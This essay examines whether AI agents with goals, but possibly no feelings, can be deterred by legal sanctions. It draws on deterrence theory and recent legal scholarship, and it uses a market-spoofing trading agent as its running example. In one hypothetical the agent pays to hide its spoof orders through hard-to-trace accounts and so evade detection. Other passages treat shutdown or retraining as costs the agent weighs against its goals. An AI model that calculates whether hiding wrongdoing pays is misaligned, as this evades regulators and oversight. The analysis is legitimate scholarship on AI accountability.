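# Deterring goal-directed AI by threatening its goals rather than making it suffer

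## Deterrence, goals and expected costs

Deterrence means getting an agent to refrain from an act because it expects to lose more from the act than it gains. Most of what lawyers, economists and philosophers know about deterrence comes from human beings, who fear fines, prison and disgrace. Some writers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) systems themselves, rather than to the companies that build them or the people who run them. They argue that if a system chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal, and it expects a forbidden act to set that goal back, then it has a reason to avoid the act whether or not it feels anything. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) builds a legal proposal on this reasoning. How far the reasoning holds depends partly on what one means by a cost, a goal and a sanction.

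### Deterrence among the aims of punishment

Philosophers usually divide justifications of punishment into retributivist and consequentialist ones. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve a burdensome response, and that this is reason enough to punish them even if crime does not fall as a result. Consequentialists defend punishment by its results, above all less crime. *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three ways punishment can reduce crime. Deterrence leaves a would-be offender's motives unchanged, but the threat of punishment gives her a prudential reason, a reason of self-interest, not to offend. Incapacitation takes away the opportunity, as when a prisoner in solitary confinement may still be willing to rob a bank but is unable to. Reform, or rehabilitation, changes the offender's motives so that she no longer wants to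 offend.

General deterrence is aimed at everyone who might offend, while specific deterrence is aimed at someone who has already been punished and would face the punishment again. Both can apply to machines under certain conditions. A penalty on one trading program can deter other programs only if they have information about it and treat it as evidence of what would happen to them. It can deter the penalized program from reoffending only if some record of the penalty is an input to its next decision.

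The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) calls punishment "burdensome" rather than painful, because some theorists deny that pain as such is the purpose. It also separates punishments, which express society's condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets, which may deter without condemning anybody. A sanction, in the sense that matters for deterring AI, is closer to a parking ticket. It is a cost that someone imposes on an agent because of what it did, and that the agent could have foreseen.

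A threatened cost deters an agent only if the agent itself sees it as a cost. Suppose a man has grown so used to jail that he no longer minds it. Philosophers disagree about whether jail still punishes him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but the disagreement hardly matters for deterrence. If he expects to be comfortable in jail, the threat of it gives him no reason to refrain.

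### From Bentham to Becker

The view that deterrence is a weighing of costs goes back at least to the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), his first rule for legislators is that the value of a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Otherwise the offender goes ahead anyway and the punishment achieves nothing. The profit of a crime is usually quick and fairly sure, whereas the punishment comes later, if at all. Bentham therefore wanted punishments to be larger the less certain and the more delayed they are. For habitual crimes that the authorities rarely detect, such as counterfeiting, he thought the punishment should outweigh the profit of the undetected offences too. Certainty here means certainty as it appears to the offender, so a sure punishment that the offender thinks unlikely counts as an unlikely one.

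Bentham answered the objection that passion does not calculate by saying that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation. But his offenders calculate pains and pleasures, and he treats an amount of punishment as an amount of pain. Another of his works, *The Rationale of Punishment*, likewise defines punishment as an evil, either a pain or a loss of pleasure. His theory would therefore not cover an agent incapable of both pain and pleasure.

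The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, also describes offenders as weighing gains against punishments, but he measures punishments in money. On his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A fine counts at its face value, and a prison term counts as the earnings the prisoner forgoes plus the value he places on lost consumption and freedom. The same sentence therefore costs more for someone who could have earned more outside. On this view, criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, because a difference in benefits and costs is enough to explain what they do. Becker adds that the theory does not require perfect knowledge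 or lightning-fast calculation.

Becker's theory leaves open that suffering helps deter people. The amount a person would pay to stay out of prison presumably depends a good deal on how prison feels, so converting the punishment into money takes that feeling into account. But the theory requires only the amount. If an agent without feelings also gives up one thing to avoid losing another, the same arithmetic applies to it.

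In Becker's notation, the expected utility of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, and U the function that turns money into utility. A rise in either p or f lowers the total. For an agent that values every unit of money equally, which economists call risk-neutral, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Now write G for what the offence gains over the best lawful alternative, and S for everything the agent loses if the sanction falls on it. The agent refrains when

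p × S > G

The product p × S is the expected cost, and p is the probability that the agent itself assigns to bearing the sanction, as Bentham's remark about appearances requires. Agents that are not risk-neutral fit the same inequality, provided that one measures G and S in utility and not in money. What changes for them is the pull of each factor. Becker shows that an offender who likes risk responds more to a given percentage rise in p than to the same rise in f, that one who dislikes risk responds more to f, and that a risk-neutral one responds equally to both. (Criminologists have tended to find that certainty matters more than severity in practice.)

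Most of Becker's essay is about how much enforcement a society should pay for. He observes that if deterrence were the only aim, a state could raise p close to 1 and set f above the gain, and offences would almost disappear. He does not recommend this, because police, courts and prisons are expensive, so offenders usually face a chance of punishment rather than a certainty.

### A trading agent that can cheat

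Nerantzi and Sartor's running example is an AI trading agent that manipulates a market. This report uses a version with round numbers, in which the agent pursues only profit. It can gain 100 by spoofing, which means placing large orders that it intends to cancel before anyone fills them, so that other traders misjudge demand. If the regulator catches and sanctions it, it loses 300. The agent estimates the chance of this at 0.5, so the expected cost is 150. This exceeds the gain by 50, so the agent refrains.

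Becker's formula lets the convicted offender keep the proceeds, so S must include any proceeds the agent has to surrender. A loss of 300 could be a fine of 300 on an agent that keeps its gain of 100, or a fine of 200 plus the surrender of that 100. Either way, the agent faces an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 200, and the expected value is again minus 50. With G and S fixed at these values, the agent would decide to offend if it believed its chance of bearing the sanction was below one in three.

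Nerantzi and Sartor work through a less favourable case. Their agent gets 10 units of utility from undetected manipulation and 8 from detected manipulation, because detection brings a reputational loss of 2. Honest trading always yields 2, and the chance of detection is 0.2. Manipulation has an expected utility of 9.6, so the agent manipulates. Adding a sanction of 100 to the reputational loss lowers that expected utility to minus 10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

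Their general standard is that a criminal sanction should exceed both the harm to the victims and the benefit to the offender. That standard alone is too weak for their own table. A sanction of 30 is three times what successful manipulation brings in, yet manipulation would still be worth 3.6, against 2 for honest trading. With a one in five chance of detection, the sanction has to exceed 38 before the agent changes course. The 100 they choose is well above that because it is large enough to make up for the low probability of detection, which is the correction Bentham asked for.

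### Goals and utility functions

These calculations assume that the trading agent has a goal and expects things. A goal-directed agent chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve some outcome. It "expects" in the sense that it has an internal estimate of what would follow from an action, and that estimate affects its choice. Nerantzi and Sartor take their account from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom a rational agent selects the action that it expects to do best on a performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. The measure might be the value of a trading agent's holdings after trading minus their value before, or the number of clicks for a system that recommends videos or products.

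A utility function does the same job when several goals compete, by putting them on one scale so that the agent can trade them off. Nerantzi and Sartor imagine a selling agent that cares about both profit and market share. By raising its price, it expects to earn an extra €20,000 and lose 15 per cent of the market. If its utility function assigns €2,000 to each percentage point, the lost share is worth €30,000, so the agent should not raise the price. An expected fine would be one more negative term in the same sum. In their model, the utility function reflects only the interests of the agent's user, so a fine paid from the user's account lowers the agent's utility even though the agent owns nothing.

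A utility function can describe an agent even if nobody has written the function down. Many current AI agents run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, and no engineer has given them an explicit table of utilities. The utility function of such an agent is a summary of how it trades one outcome against another, and the summary may fit badly if the agent's choices are inconsistent.

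Some automated systems have no goals in this sense. A reflex agent follows fixed rules that link what it detects directly to what it does, as when a program sells a stock whenever the price crosses a set level. A goal-directed trader may place the same order because it predicts that the order will make money. If the fine for that order rises, the goal-directed trader may stop, but the reflex program will continue until somebody rewrites it, because predicted costs play no part in how it works. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed, the authorities traced spoofing orders to Navinder Sarao. His program carried out a strategy that he had chosen, so any threat would have had to work on him.

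### Goal frustration and suffering

Goal frustration is making an agent's goal less fully achieved than it would otherwise have been. When the trading agent loses 300, its goal of profit is set back by 300. We can measure that setback without knowing what the loss feels like to the agent, or whether it feels like anything. Suffering is an experience that feels bad to the one who has it. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together in people, but one can occur without the other. A chess program that loses its queen is less likely to win, but few people think it minds. If a woman spends her life establishing a nature reserve and a developer builds over it after her death, her goal is frustrated but she feels nothing.

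Someone can also suffer when her plans succeed, as when she has a toothache on a day when everything else goes well. She presumably also has the goal of being free from pain, and perhaps all suffering frustrates some goal in this way. Even then, goals could be frustrated without suffering, and the case for deterring an unfeeling machine depends only on that possibility. It does not assume that AI systems feel nothing, so it would still hold if some of them turned out to have feelings.

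For deterrence to work, the agent must also foresee the frustration of its goals. An unexpected setback, however large, has no influence on the decision that led to it.

### Training penalties, sanctions and shutdown

People use the phrase "punishing an AI" for at least three things, and only one of them is deterrence.

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers let a model act, score what it did, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. A training penalty lowers the score. It changes later behaviour whether or not the model anticipated it, and in that respect it is more like reform than a threat. Suppose developers subtract 300 from the trading agent's score whenever it spoofs in a simulated market, and after many rounds it stops. The training may have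 given it a fixed disposition against spoofing, in which case it should abstain even where nobody could catch it. Or it may have learned to predict penalties and weigh them against profit, in which case it will spoof wherever it predicts none. A threat can deter an agent that weighs penalties, but is unnecessary for one with the fixed disposition.

An anticipated sanction influences an agent while it is still deciding what to do. The trading agent has information about the rule, estimates its chance of bearing the loss, and calculates that honest trading is more profitable. The threat doesn't change the agent's parameters, and if it succeeds, nobody has to carry it out.

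Shutdown may be neither of these. An exchange that cuts off the trading agent halfway through a run of spoof orders incapacitates it, just as it would a reflex program. But shutdown can also be a sanction if the agent knew beforehand that spoofing would lead to it and took into account the future profits it would lose. Retraining can similarly be both a sanction and a training penalty. If a model foresees that its developers will modify it for offending, and that its present goals would fare worse afterwards, the prospect is a sanction that can deter it. The modification itself still works by altering the model's parameters, like any other training penalty.

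## The argument that a goal is enough

One can state the case for deterring a machine that may feel nothing in five premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a goal.
2. It foresees the consequences of the actions open to it, and takes the action that it expects to serve the goal best.
3. It expects that someone may sanction it if it commits a certain forbidden act, and that the sanction would set its goal back.
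4. The expected setback is larger than what the act would gain over the best lawful alternative.
5. Nothing else the agent could do, such as committing the act and hiding it, would serve the goal better than obeying.

Therefore the agent refrains from the act, whether or not it feels anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises. By premise 4, obeying is better for the goal than committing the act openly, and by premise 5, it is better than every other option, so an agent that takes the best option obeys. None of the premises involves pain, fear or regret, so an agent that satisfies all five will refrain from the act whether or not it has feelings.

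The fifth premise is easy to overlook. The trading agent described earlier expects to gain 100 by spoofing but has a 0.5 chance of a sanction of 300, an expected loss of 150, so it trades honestly. Suppose it could pay 20 to place the orders through accounts that are hard to trace, cutting the chance of the sanction to 0.1 and the expected loss from it to 30. Hidden spoofing would then be worth 100 − 20 − 30, or 50, and the agent would choose it, even though open spoofing would still lose 50 on average.

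The second premise describes an ideal agent. Real systems miscalculate, miss options and sometimes act at random, so a weaker version of the argument suits them better. If an agent is more likely to take an action when it expects that action to serve its goal better, then a threat that makes it expect the forbidden act to serve its goal less well will make it commit that act less often.

Anyone who thinks that a particular machine would not refrain has to reject one of the premises for that machine. Later sections examine how each premise can fail. A sanction does not set back an agent that does not mind being shut down and has nothing else to lose (premise 3). If the authorities are unlikely to catch the agent, or it doubts that they will carry out the threat, the expected setback may be too small (premise 4). A short-sighted agent ignores a sanction that arrives late (premise 2), and a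 resourceful one may find evasion the better option (premise 5). Experiments on present AI agents bear on whether they have stable goals and act on predicted losses. The words "whether or not it feels anything" raise the separate question of whether suffering deters humans in a way that no other loss could.

### Kaplan's coffee robot

Jerry Kaplan (2015), in *Officer, arrest that robot!*, introduces the argument with a story about a household robot that learns social behaviour by watching people. It has recently seen a crowd admire a passer-by who held down a purse snatcher. While out fetching a coffee, it sees a man take a woman's purse over her objections, so it wrestles him to the ground and calls the police. The man and woman turn out to be a married couple who were arguing over the car keys. The owner and the manufacturer both escape liability, so the judge sentences the robot. He orders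 its memory erased and the robot handed over to the man for a year.

Kaplan admits that this in effect punishes the owner. To work out how to punish the robot itself, he looks at how companies are punished. Courts fine companies, void their contracts, exclude them from markets and, in extreme cases, close them down, even though a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", as the English lord chancellor Edward Thurlow remarked. Kaplan argues that fines deter companies because companies have a goal, usually to make money. He says humans and "synthetic intellects" have goals too, so punishing an AI means interfering with its ability to achieve them. He grants that this may lack the emotional impact it would have on a person, but he still expects it to deter and rehabilitate, because a system rationally programmed to pursue its goals will change its behaviour when it encounters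 obstacles.

Deterrence requires a robot to foresee a penalty. A robot that finds the café door locked and tries another entrance is only responding to a setback that has already happened, which a very simple machine can do. Kaplan comes closer to deterrence when he adds that it might be enough for the robot to see other instances of itself held to account, because it could then predict the penalty before acting. But his example is awkward because the robot wrongly believed that it was stopping a crime. A threat could at most have made it look for better evidence before tackling anyone. Erasing its memory removes the experience that misled it, which is reform. If the erasure also removes its memory of the trial, the robot cannot take the penalty into account next time.

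Kaplan's most useful remark is that the punishment should fit the criminal as well as the crime. A fine sets back an agent that pursues money. But a system that chooses which videos to recommend only by the number of clicks it expects would recommend the same ones however heavily a court fined the company that runs it, because its goal doesn't include money. It would lose clicks if it were banned from recommending anything for a week, so that threat might work.

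### The machina economica

Nerantzi and Sartor develop the argument in much more detail. Their *machina economica* is a machine version of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational human of economic theory. It pursues goals and has a utility function. They assume that its goals include making money and avoiding losses, so a fine is certain to set back its goals. They call the purest type a *machina economicissima*, which considers only its user's interests.

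They write about what they and others call hard AI crime, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no human intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. (In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) sort the harms that AI systems cause into easy, medium and hard cases, and find a gap in culpability only in the hard ones.) Their trading agent may learn that it can profit from spoofing, or from "pinging", which means placing and cancelling many orders to find out what prices other traders would accept.

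Placing and cancelling orders is legal unless the trader does it for a certain purpose, which makes it manipulation. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore need to show that a machine can act for a purpose. They argue that it can because it chooses manipulation as a means to profit, and criminal law already treats a knowingly chosen means as intended. Intention also matters to them because intended conduct is the kind that a threat can influence. An agent that plans to cancel orders could change its plan to avoid a fine, but the fine gives it no reason to act differently if it cancels them by accident.

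A human trader who did this would be guilty of a crime, but Nerantzi and Sartor do not think the machine is. On the prevailing view in criminal law, guilt requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons, and their machine responds only to self-interested ones. Like an infant, it can act on purpose without being blameworthy. As long as lawyers ask whom to blame, they can either weaken the conditions for blame or leave such acts without criminal punishment. Nerantzi and Sartor find both options unsatisfactory, so they propose a system of sanctions outside criminal law that aims only to deter.

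Such a system would be objectionable for human beings. Hegel complained that punishing people purely for deterrence treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Other critics point out that real offenders are often badly informed and do not weigh the benefits of a crime against the penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that their machines have no moral rights to violate, and that engineers design them to make such calculations. Anyone who thinks machines might have moral rights will dispute the first reply. The second is true of the *machina economica* by definition, but it doesn't show how many AI systems fit that definition. Nerantzi and Sartor wrote in 2024 that such machines were still rare and mostly in laboratories and universities.

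Nerantzi and Sartor's formula for the size of the sanction depends on a difference between civil and criminal law. Civil damages make a wrongdoer pay for the harm, so he goes ahead only if the act is worth more to him than the compensation he expects to pay. Criminal sanctions are meant to stop the act altogether, which is why they set the sanction for market manipulation as high as 100 units.

They do not want the sanction to be infinite, partly because a regulator might sanction the wrong agent and partly because some acts that look like crimes are justified, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a storm. Their machine cannot judge such cases morally. As an imperfect substitute, they suggest that it should break the law when the benefit outweighs even a stiff sanction.

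The substitute seems to justify the wrong violations. In the paper's example, with everything else fixed, manipulation becomes worthwhile again once an undetected offence brings in more than 22.4 units. An unusually lucrative fraud would therefore count as justified, but breaking a rule to save a stranger would not, because the *machina economicissima* counts only its user's interests.

Their model also assumes that the machine has no better option than obeying. The machine can only manipulate or trade honestly, and they stipulate that it cannot influence the one in five chance of detection, so it has no way to hide what it does.

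### Competent agents and legal incentives

In *How to Count AIs*, two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) make the broader claim that competent AI agents will refrain from harmful behaviour if the law responds to it with a sanction that, on net, impedes their goals. "Competent" implies that the agents can foresee the sanction and choose accordingly, and "on net" means that they would lose more from the sanction than they would gain from the behaviour. They are writing about agents built on language models, and they do not think that anyone has to build in a sensitivity to fines.

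As evidence, Arbel and colleagues point out that goal-directed AI agents already adjust when something hinders their goals. An agent planning a poetry reading decides where to hold it and whom to invite, and no human reviews most of these decisions. If old hardware makes a tool slow, the agent moves the work to the cloud. Arbel and colleagues infer that it would adjust to legal consequences too, even if its training never covered them, as long as those consequences affect its goal and it learns of them while it is working.

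They also explain why one would want to threaten the AI as well as its owner. If a Wal-Mart employee murders someone for reasons of his own, Wal-Mart may have had no way of knowing what he was planning. The employee knew, and he could have prevented the murder simply by not committing it. The owner of an AI agent is often in Wal-Mart's position, because the owner does not know exactly what the agent's goals are and cannot watch every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. (The sanction must then fall on the AI that acted, which is hard to arrange when AI systems copy and merge.)

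Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are treating machines like people, since penalties work on humans by frustrating desires, arousing fear and inflicting pain. They answer that their argument requires none of this. They define an agent as something that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean it in a purely behaviourist sense, as a way to help predict what the AI will do. They make no claim about what goes on inside it or whether it minds failing.

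Relying on behaviour keeps the argument clear of disputes about consciousness, but not all goal-directed behaviour shows that a system can be deterred. One example given of how widely living things respond to incentives is that *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. However, a bacterium responds only to toxins that are already present, and a warning about future toxins would not change its course. Similarly, an AI agent that switches to another software tool when the first one fails has so far shown only that it responds to something that has already happened. Showing that it could be deterred would require warning it of a future harm to its goals and seeing whether it changed its plan. A behaviourist can accept this test because it still measures only behaviour.

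Other scholars have assumed that machines would fail this test. *Liability for Robots* starts by assuming that robots are insensitive to threats of legal liability. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) thought that AI as then operated and envisioned would probably not respond to punishment, although they accepted that a responsive AI was possible in theory. They argued that punishing an AI, for instance by destroying it, could still deter its developers, owners and users, who would lose the income from it. They were answering Peter Asaro, who holds that deterrence makes sense only for moral agents who can recognise that their own choices resemble those of others who were punished.

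Asaro's condition is plausible when an agent has to learn from an example. But an agent that can read the rule and the penalty does not need an example, and it does not have to be a moral agent to recognise that a planned trade counts as spoofing. The writers may disagree mostly because they had different machines in mind. A program with no input for legal information cannot react to a new fine, whatever its goal is, but an agent built on a language model can read about the fine while it works.

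### What a fined company proves

Like Kaplan, Arbel and colleagues draw a comparison with companies in their main proposal. They want the law to recognise "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. If it had to pay damages, it would lose resources that could have furthered its goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect its AI managers to take precautions even if none of them cares about obeying the law for its own sake. They think the law would be giving A-corps the same kind of incentives it already gives other nonhuman entities.

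The difficulty is that ordinary companies are run by people. A fine reduces a company's profits, but the directors who decide whether to fix prices also have bonuses, reputations and jobs to worry about. Abbott and Sarch make a related point about how courts attribute guilty states of mind to companies. They note that a company consists of the humans who act for it, while an AI need not come with any such people. Their point concerns guilt, but it also applies to deterrence. Fines may deter companies because companies have goals or because directors have feelings, and the fact that fines work doesn't show which explanation is right.

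The comparison with a company proves that the entity a threat would harm need not be the one that feels the harm. Whether a threat could work if nobody involved felt anything depends on what the people in the company contribute, which the comparison does not establish.

A compliance officer at a company whose only goal is profit works out that a price-fixing scheme would bring in €100 million and carry an expected fine of €150 million, so she advises against it. If the expected fine were €50 million, she would advise the company to go ahead. The two fines lead to opposite decisions, yet they may make little difference to how she feels, since she would not pay either of them. Her feelings, such as wanting to keep her job, help explain why she does the calculation carefully, but the figures determine her advice.

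In a machine, something else would have to ensure that the calculation takes place and determines what the machine does. Its design or training might do this, but only if the machine has a goal and chooses by foreseen consequences, which are the argument's first two premises. The comparison with companies makes the conclusion easier to believe, but it is not independent evidence for those premises. Deterring A-corps would depend on them too, because if the AI managers ignored future losses, a threatened fine would change nothing until the human owners, who can feel, stepped in.

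Arbel and colleagues add that badly organised A-corps would run out of money and disappear. The same might happen to A-corps that repeatedly had to pay damages, and the survivors would then mostly be law-abiding. This would be selection rather than deterrence, since it could happen without any AI foreseeing a penalty.

### Why not simply forbid the act?

If a designer can make an agent take the penalty for spoofing into account, she can presumably make it refuse to spoof. Abbott and Sarch raise a version of this objection in a footnote. They write that programming an AI in advance to obey the criminal law may be more effective than programming it to adapt after a conviction, and that this is easier for simple rules than for flexible ones. A programmer can tell a self-driving car never to run a red light, but it is harder to add an exception for emergencies when nobody has listed them.

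Nerantzi and Sartor accept that engineers could build machines that are not purely self-interested. A *machina benevolens* would give everyone's interests the same weight as its user's. They think it would be hard to build and probably inefficient, since it would have to estimate how each action would affect everyone concerned. It might work where the effects are easy to specify, as when a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident minimises the total harm. They consider a *machina legalis*, or law-abiding machine, more feasible. Before acting, it would check whether its most profitable option was legal and reject it if not. It could also handle some exceptions, using existing programming techniques for reasoning about them.

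Their first reason for still designing sanctions for the self-interested machine is technical. A *machina economicissima* needs only one mechanism, which adds expected sanctions to its other costs, while a *machina legalis* needs one mechanism to rank its options and another to veto some of them. This advantage seems small, because both machines have to recognise that a planned trade would be spoofing, and once a machine can do that, ruling out the trade is not much harder than subtracting a fine.

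Their second reason is that the law does not always aim for full compliance. Suppose a selling agent has promised goods to one buyer, and another buyer offers 60 more. Breaking the first contract means paying 25 in damages, which fully covers the first buyer's loss. The agent then gains 35 and nobody is worse off. Lawyers call this efficient breach, and American law generally allows it. A machine with an absolute rule to perform its contracts would reject the offer, while one that treats damages as a cost would accept it. This is a good reason for using costs in contract law, and perhaps for some kinds of pollution. It does not apply to market manipulation, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to stop completely. A prohibition is better there because it still applies when the profit is high or detection is unlikely.

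They largely concede this for the gravest crimes. They describe a hybrid machine that would treat acts such as homicide as absolutely forbidden and attach very high penalties to lesser offences. They also suggest that people who deploy AI agents should have a duty to equip them with some compliance mechanism where the technology exists, and either a law-abiding module or a table of fines would satisfy that duty.

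The third and stronger reason draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because it lets him predict what will happen to him. Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) had already applied this idea to robotics, but to stress how legal incentives shape the profit-maximising firms that build the machines. Nerantzi and Sartor apply it to the machines themselves. Lawmakers have to allow for bad men as well as good ones, so they should also allow for machines that are indifferent to the law.

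The objection assumes that whoever wants the prohibition also writes the program, but a financial regulator does not write the code of every trading agent. Designers may also fail to produce the behaviour they want. Arbel and colleagues compare training a language model to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn to avoid the living room but still urinate in the bedroom. Similarly, a model that developers penalised for spoofing in one market might learn to avoid spoofing only in that market.

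The same problem arises when designers try to train a model to attach an internal penalty to an act, because a model that can learn the wrong rule can also learn the wrong size of penalty. A sanction from outside partly avoids this problem because it works on whatever goal the agent actually has, provided that somebody knows the goal well enough to threaten it. Deterrence is therefore most useful as a backstop for agents whose designers did not forbid the act, or tried to and failed.

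### When a built-in cost deters

Under Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal, some deployers would equip their agents to take expected sanctions into account. This can be deterrence even if it looks as if a programmer has merely changed a number. If a designer makes an agent pursue profit and a regulator then threatens that profit, the threat can deter the agent in the full sense, although its concern for profit came from the designer. Human beings did not choose to dislike pain either, and threats of pain can still deter them.

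An agent is not deterred, however, if its designer attaches the penalty to the act itself. Two trading agents might both refrain from spoofing for different reasons. One reads the regulator's rules and calculates an expected fine of 150, which is more than spoofing would earn. The other has a line in its program that subtracts 150 from the value of any plan that includes spoofing. If the regulator abolishes the fine and nobody changes either program, the first agent starts to spoof because it no longer expects a fine. The second still refrains, because its aversion to spoofing is built in and never depended on a sanction. That may well make it the safer of the two.

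Some designs fall in between. A firm might give its agent a table of expected fines and update the table whenever the law changes. The agent would then respond to the regulator's threats indirectly, through the firm's updates. If the firm stopped updating the table, the agent would keep avoiding acts that no longer carried a penalty and would ignore new penalties.

The later work on AI crime tends to blur this distinction. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project proposes to deter AI agents with a legal compliance mechanism, such as an "AI deterrence formula". It also holds that only humans can be punished, namely those who fail to install the mechanism or who delegate carelessly. If the formula contains fines that someone really would levy on the human user, and the agent's goal includes the user's money, the agent faces an external cost, and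 the prospect of that cost can deter it. If no one would ever levy the fines, and the figures serve only to steer the agent away from certain acts, the formula is a prohibition written in the form of fines.

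## What suffering does in human deterrence, and whether a cost can replace it

Fines, prison and disgrace deter people partly because people find them unpleasant and fear them. The suffering, or the fear of it, marks an outcome as bad, makes the outcome hard to ignore, helps people learn from their own punishment and other people's, and gives punishment much of its moral meaning. A threat can deter a machine that feels nothing only if something else performs whichever of these functions deterrence requires.

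### Marking an outcome as bad

When a child burns her hand on a stove, the pain makes it obvious that burns are bad for her, so she does not have to work it out. From then on, the prospect of pain gives her a reason not to touch the stove.

A penalty in a machine's objective can do the same job if the machine uses it to choose between plans. The 300 that the trading agent expects to lose counts against spoofing because the agent subtracts expected losses when it compares its plans, then takes the plan with the highest total. The same negative number would deter nothing if it sat in a log file that the agent never consulted. Deterrence therefore needs a link between predicting an outcome and avoiding it. Felt badness supplies much of that link in people, and the decision procedure supplies it in the trading agent.

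*The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of language models, defines pain largely by its effects, as an internal state that its subject typically dislikes and that goes with avoidance, attempts to end the state, and disruption of normal reasoning. It avoids the word "suffering" because suffering plausibly requires conscious experience. On these definitions a machine might have pain without suffering, but deterrence requires neither. A fine can deter the trading agent even if the agent is in no disagreeable state while considering it, as long as the agent ranks the future with the fine below the one without it.

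### Being hard to ignore

People often know that something is bad for them and do it anyway. Fear helps deter them because it is difficult to put aside. A human trader about to place a spoof order may feel her stomach tighten at the thought of an investigation, even if she is trying not to think about it.

In a 2026 preprint, *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, Hu and Rong propose treating pain as a corrective feedback signal, and they argue that it works so well partly because it is hard to ignore. They also cite evidence that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. This makes people easier to deter. The trading agent, which stands to gain 100 or lose 200 overall, offends unless its chance of bearing the sanction is above one in three. A human trader who faces the same stakes but counts every loss double would refrain if the chance were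 above one in five. The regulator can get the unfeeling agent to refrain at the same threshold by raising its overall loss from 200 to 400.

More difficult evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Hu and Rong write that these patients can state the rules of a gambling task and predict the outcomes, yet keep making choices that harm them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio attributes this to a lack of the bodily signals that normally warn people off a bad option. Hu and Rong conclude that a person can know an outcome is bad without that knowledge constraining what they do.

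That conclusion seems right, but it does not show that the constraint has to be a feeling. A bodily signal such as sweating can influence a decision without the person noticing it. The patients also show only how human brains turn knowledge into choice, and other systems might do it differently. For example, a program that always picks the option with the highest estimated total value acts directly on its estimate of a loss.

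An agent built on a language model may well have such a gap. It might give the correct fine for spoofing when asked, yet place spoof orders because nothing in its task prompted it to consider the fine. Putting a cost in the objective does not guarantee that the agent considers it at the right moment, so designers would have to add something more. They could reduce the risk without giving the agent fear, for instance by making it check the rules before every large order.

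### Learning from punishment

People remember being punished because it hurts. Hu and Rong think AI agents need something that serves the same function, which they call consequence reception. A sanction must produce a lasting change in whatever generates the agent's future behaviour. This requires a bounded entity for the sanction to fall on, a place where signals accumulate, a process that turns those signals into lasting changes, and future behaviour that depends on those changes. Hu and Rong do not claim that such a system would feel anything.

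They argue that current language-model agents meet none of the four conditions. An agent's memory can be wiped or moved to another system, and its parameters stay fixed after deployment. Telling it about a punishment only adds words to its prompt. "Remove the prompt and the punishment vanishes", they write. They conclude that deterrence, which they think requires all four conditions, cannot work on such agents.

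This is too strong, because a threat can deter an agent that has never been punished. Suppose the trading agent starts every morning with no memory of the day before. It reads the regulator's rules and last year's enforcement figures, calculates that spoofing carries an expected loss of 150, and trades honestly. Its parameters never change, and it has never been sanctioned, but the regulator's records give it the information it needs. Human deterrence often works in a similar way, since most people who stay honest for fear of prison have never been in one. Hu and Rong describe learning from one's own punishment, which matters for specific deterrence and for reform.

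Hu and Rong show the same confusion when they criticize the A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose. They object that a fine would move the company's money around but leave the AIs that made the decision unchanged. That is a good objection if the fine is meant to teach the AIs something afterwards. But if the AIs foresaw the fine and it would have set back their goals, it could have changed their decision beforehand. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise describes a sanction as corrective feedback that lets an agent learn from its errors, which is closer to reform than to a threat.

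Even learning from one's own mistakes may not require anything unpleasant. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* imagines a military robot with "machine guilt". When its commanders blame it for attacking soldiers who were trying to surrender, it represents the attack as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and revises how it evaluates similar actions. Human guilt does this too, but it also feels bad, and the essay argues that a robot could do the same without the bad feeling. The essay concedes that such robots are a long way off.

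Suffering's role in learning from other people's punishment is easier to replace. Suppose the trading agent believes that the regulator sanctions one spoofer in five. With 300 at stake, the expected loss is 60, less than the gain of 100, so the agent spoofs. Then it reads that the regulator sanctioned two in five last year. The expected loss rises to 120, and the agent stops. A human trader who reads the same news might also imagine herself on trial, but the new figure is enough to deter the agent.

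### Moral meaning

Many people think a murderer's sentence should be hard on him, and not only because it may deter other murderers. If he deserves to suffer, no loss imposed on an unfeeling machine can replace his suffering. If the hardship is meant to express condemnation, a machine might be a suitable target, because condemnation is also addressed to other people. Abbott and Sarch report Christina Mulligan's argument that revenge on robots may satisfy the people whom robots have harmed.

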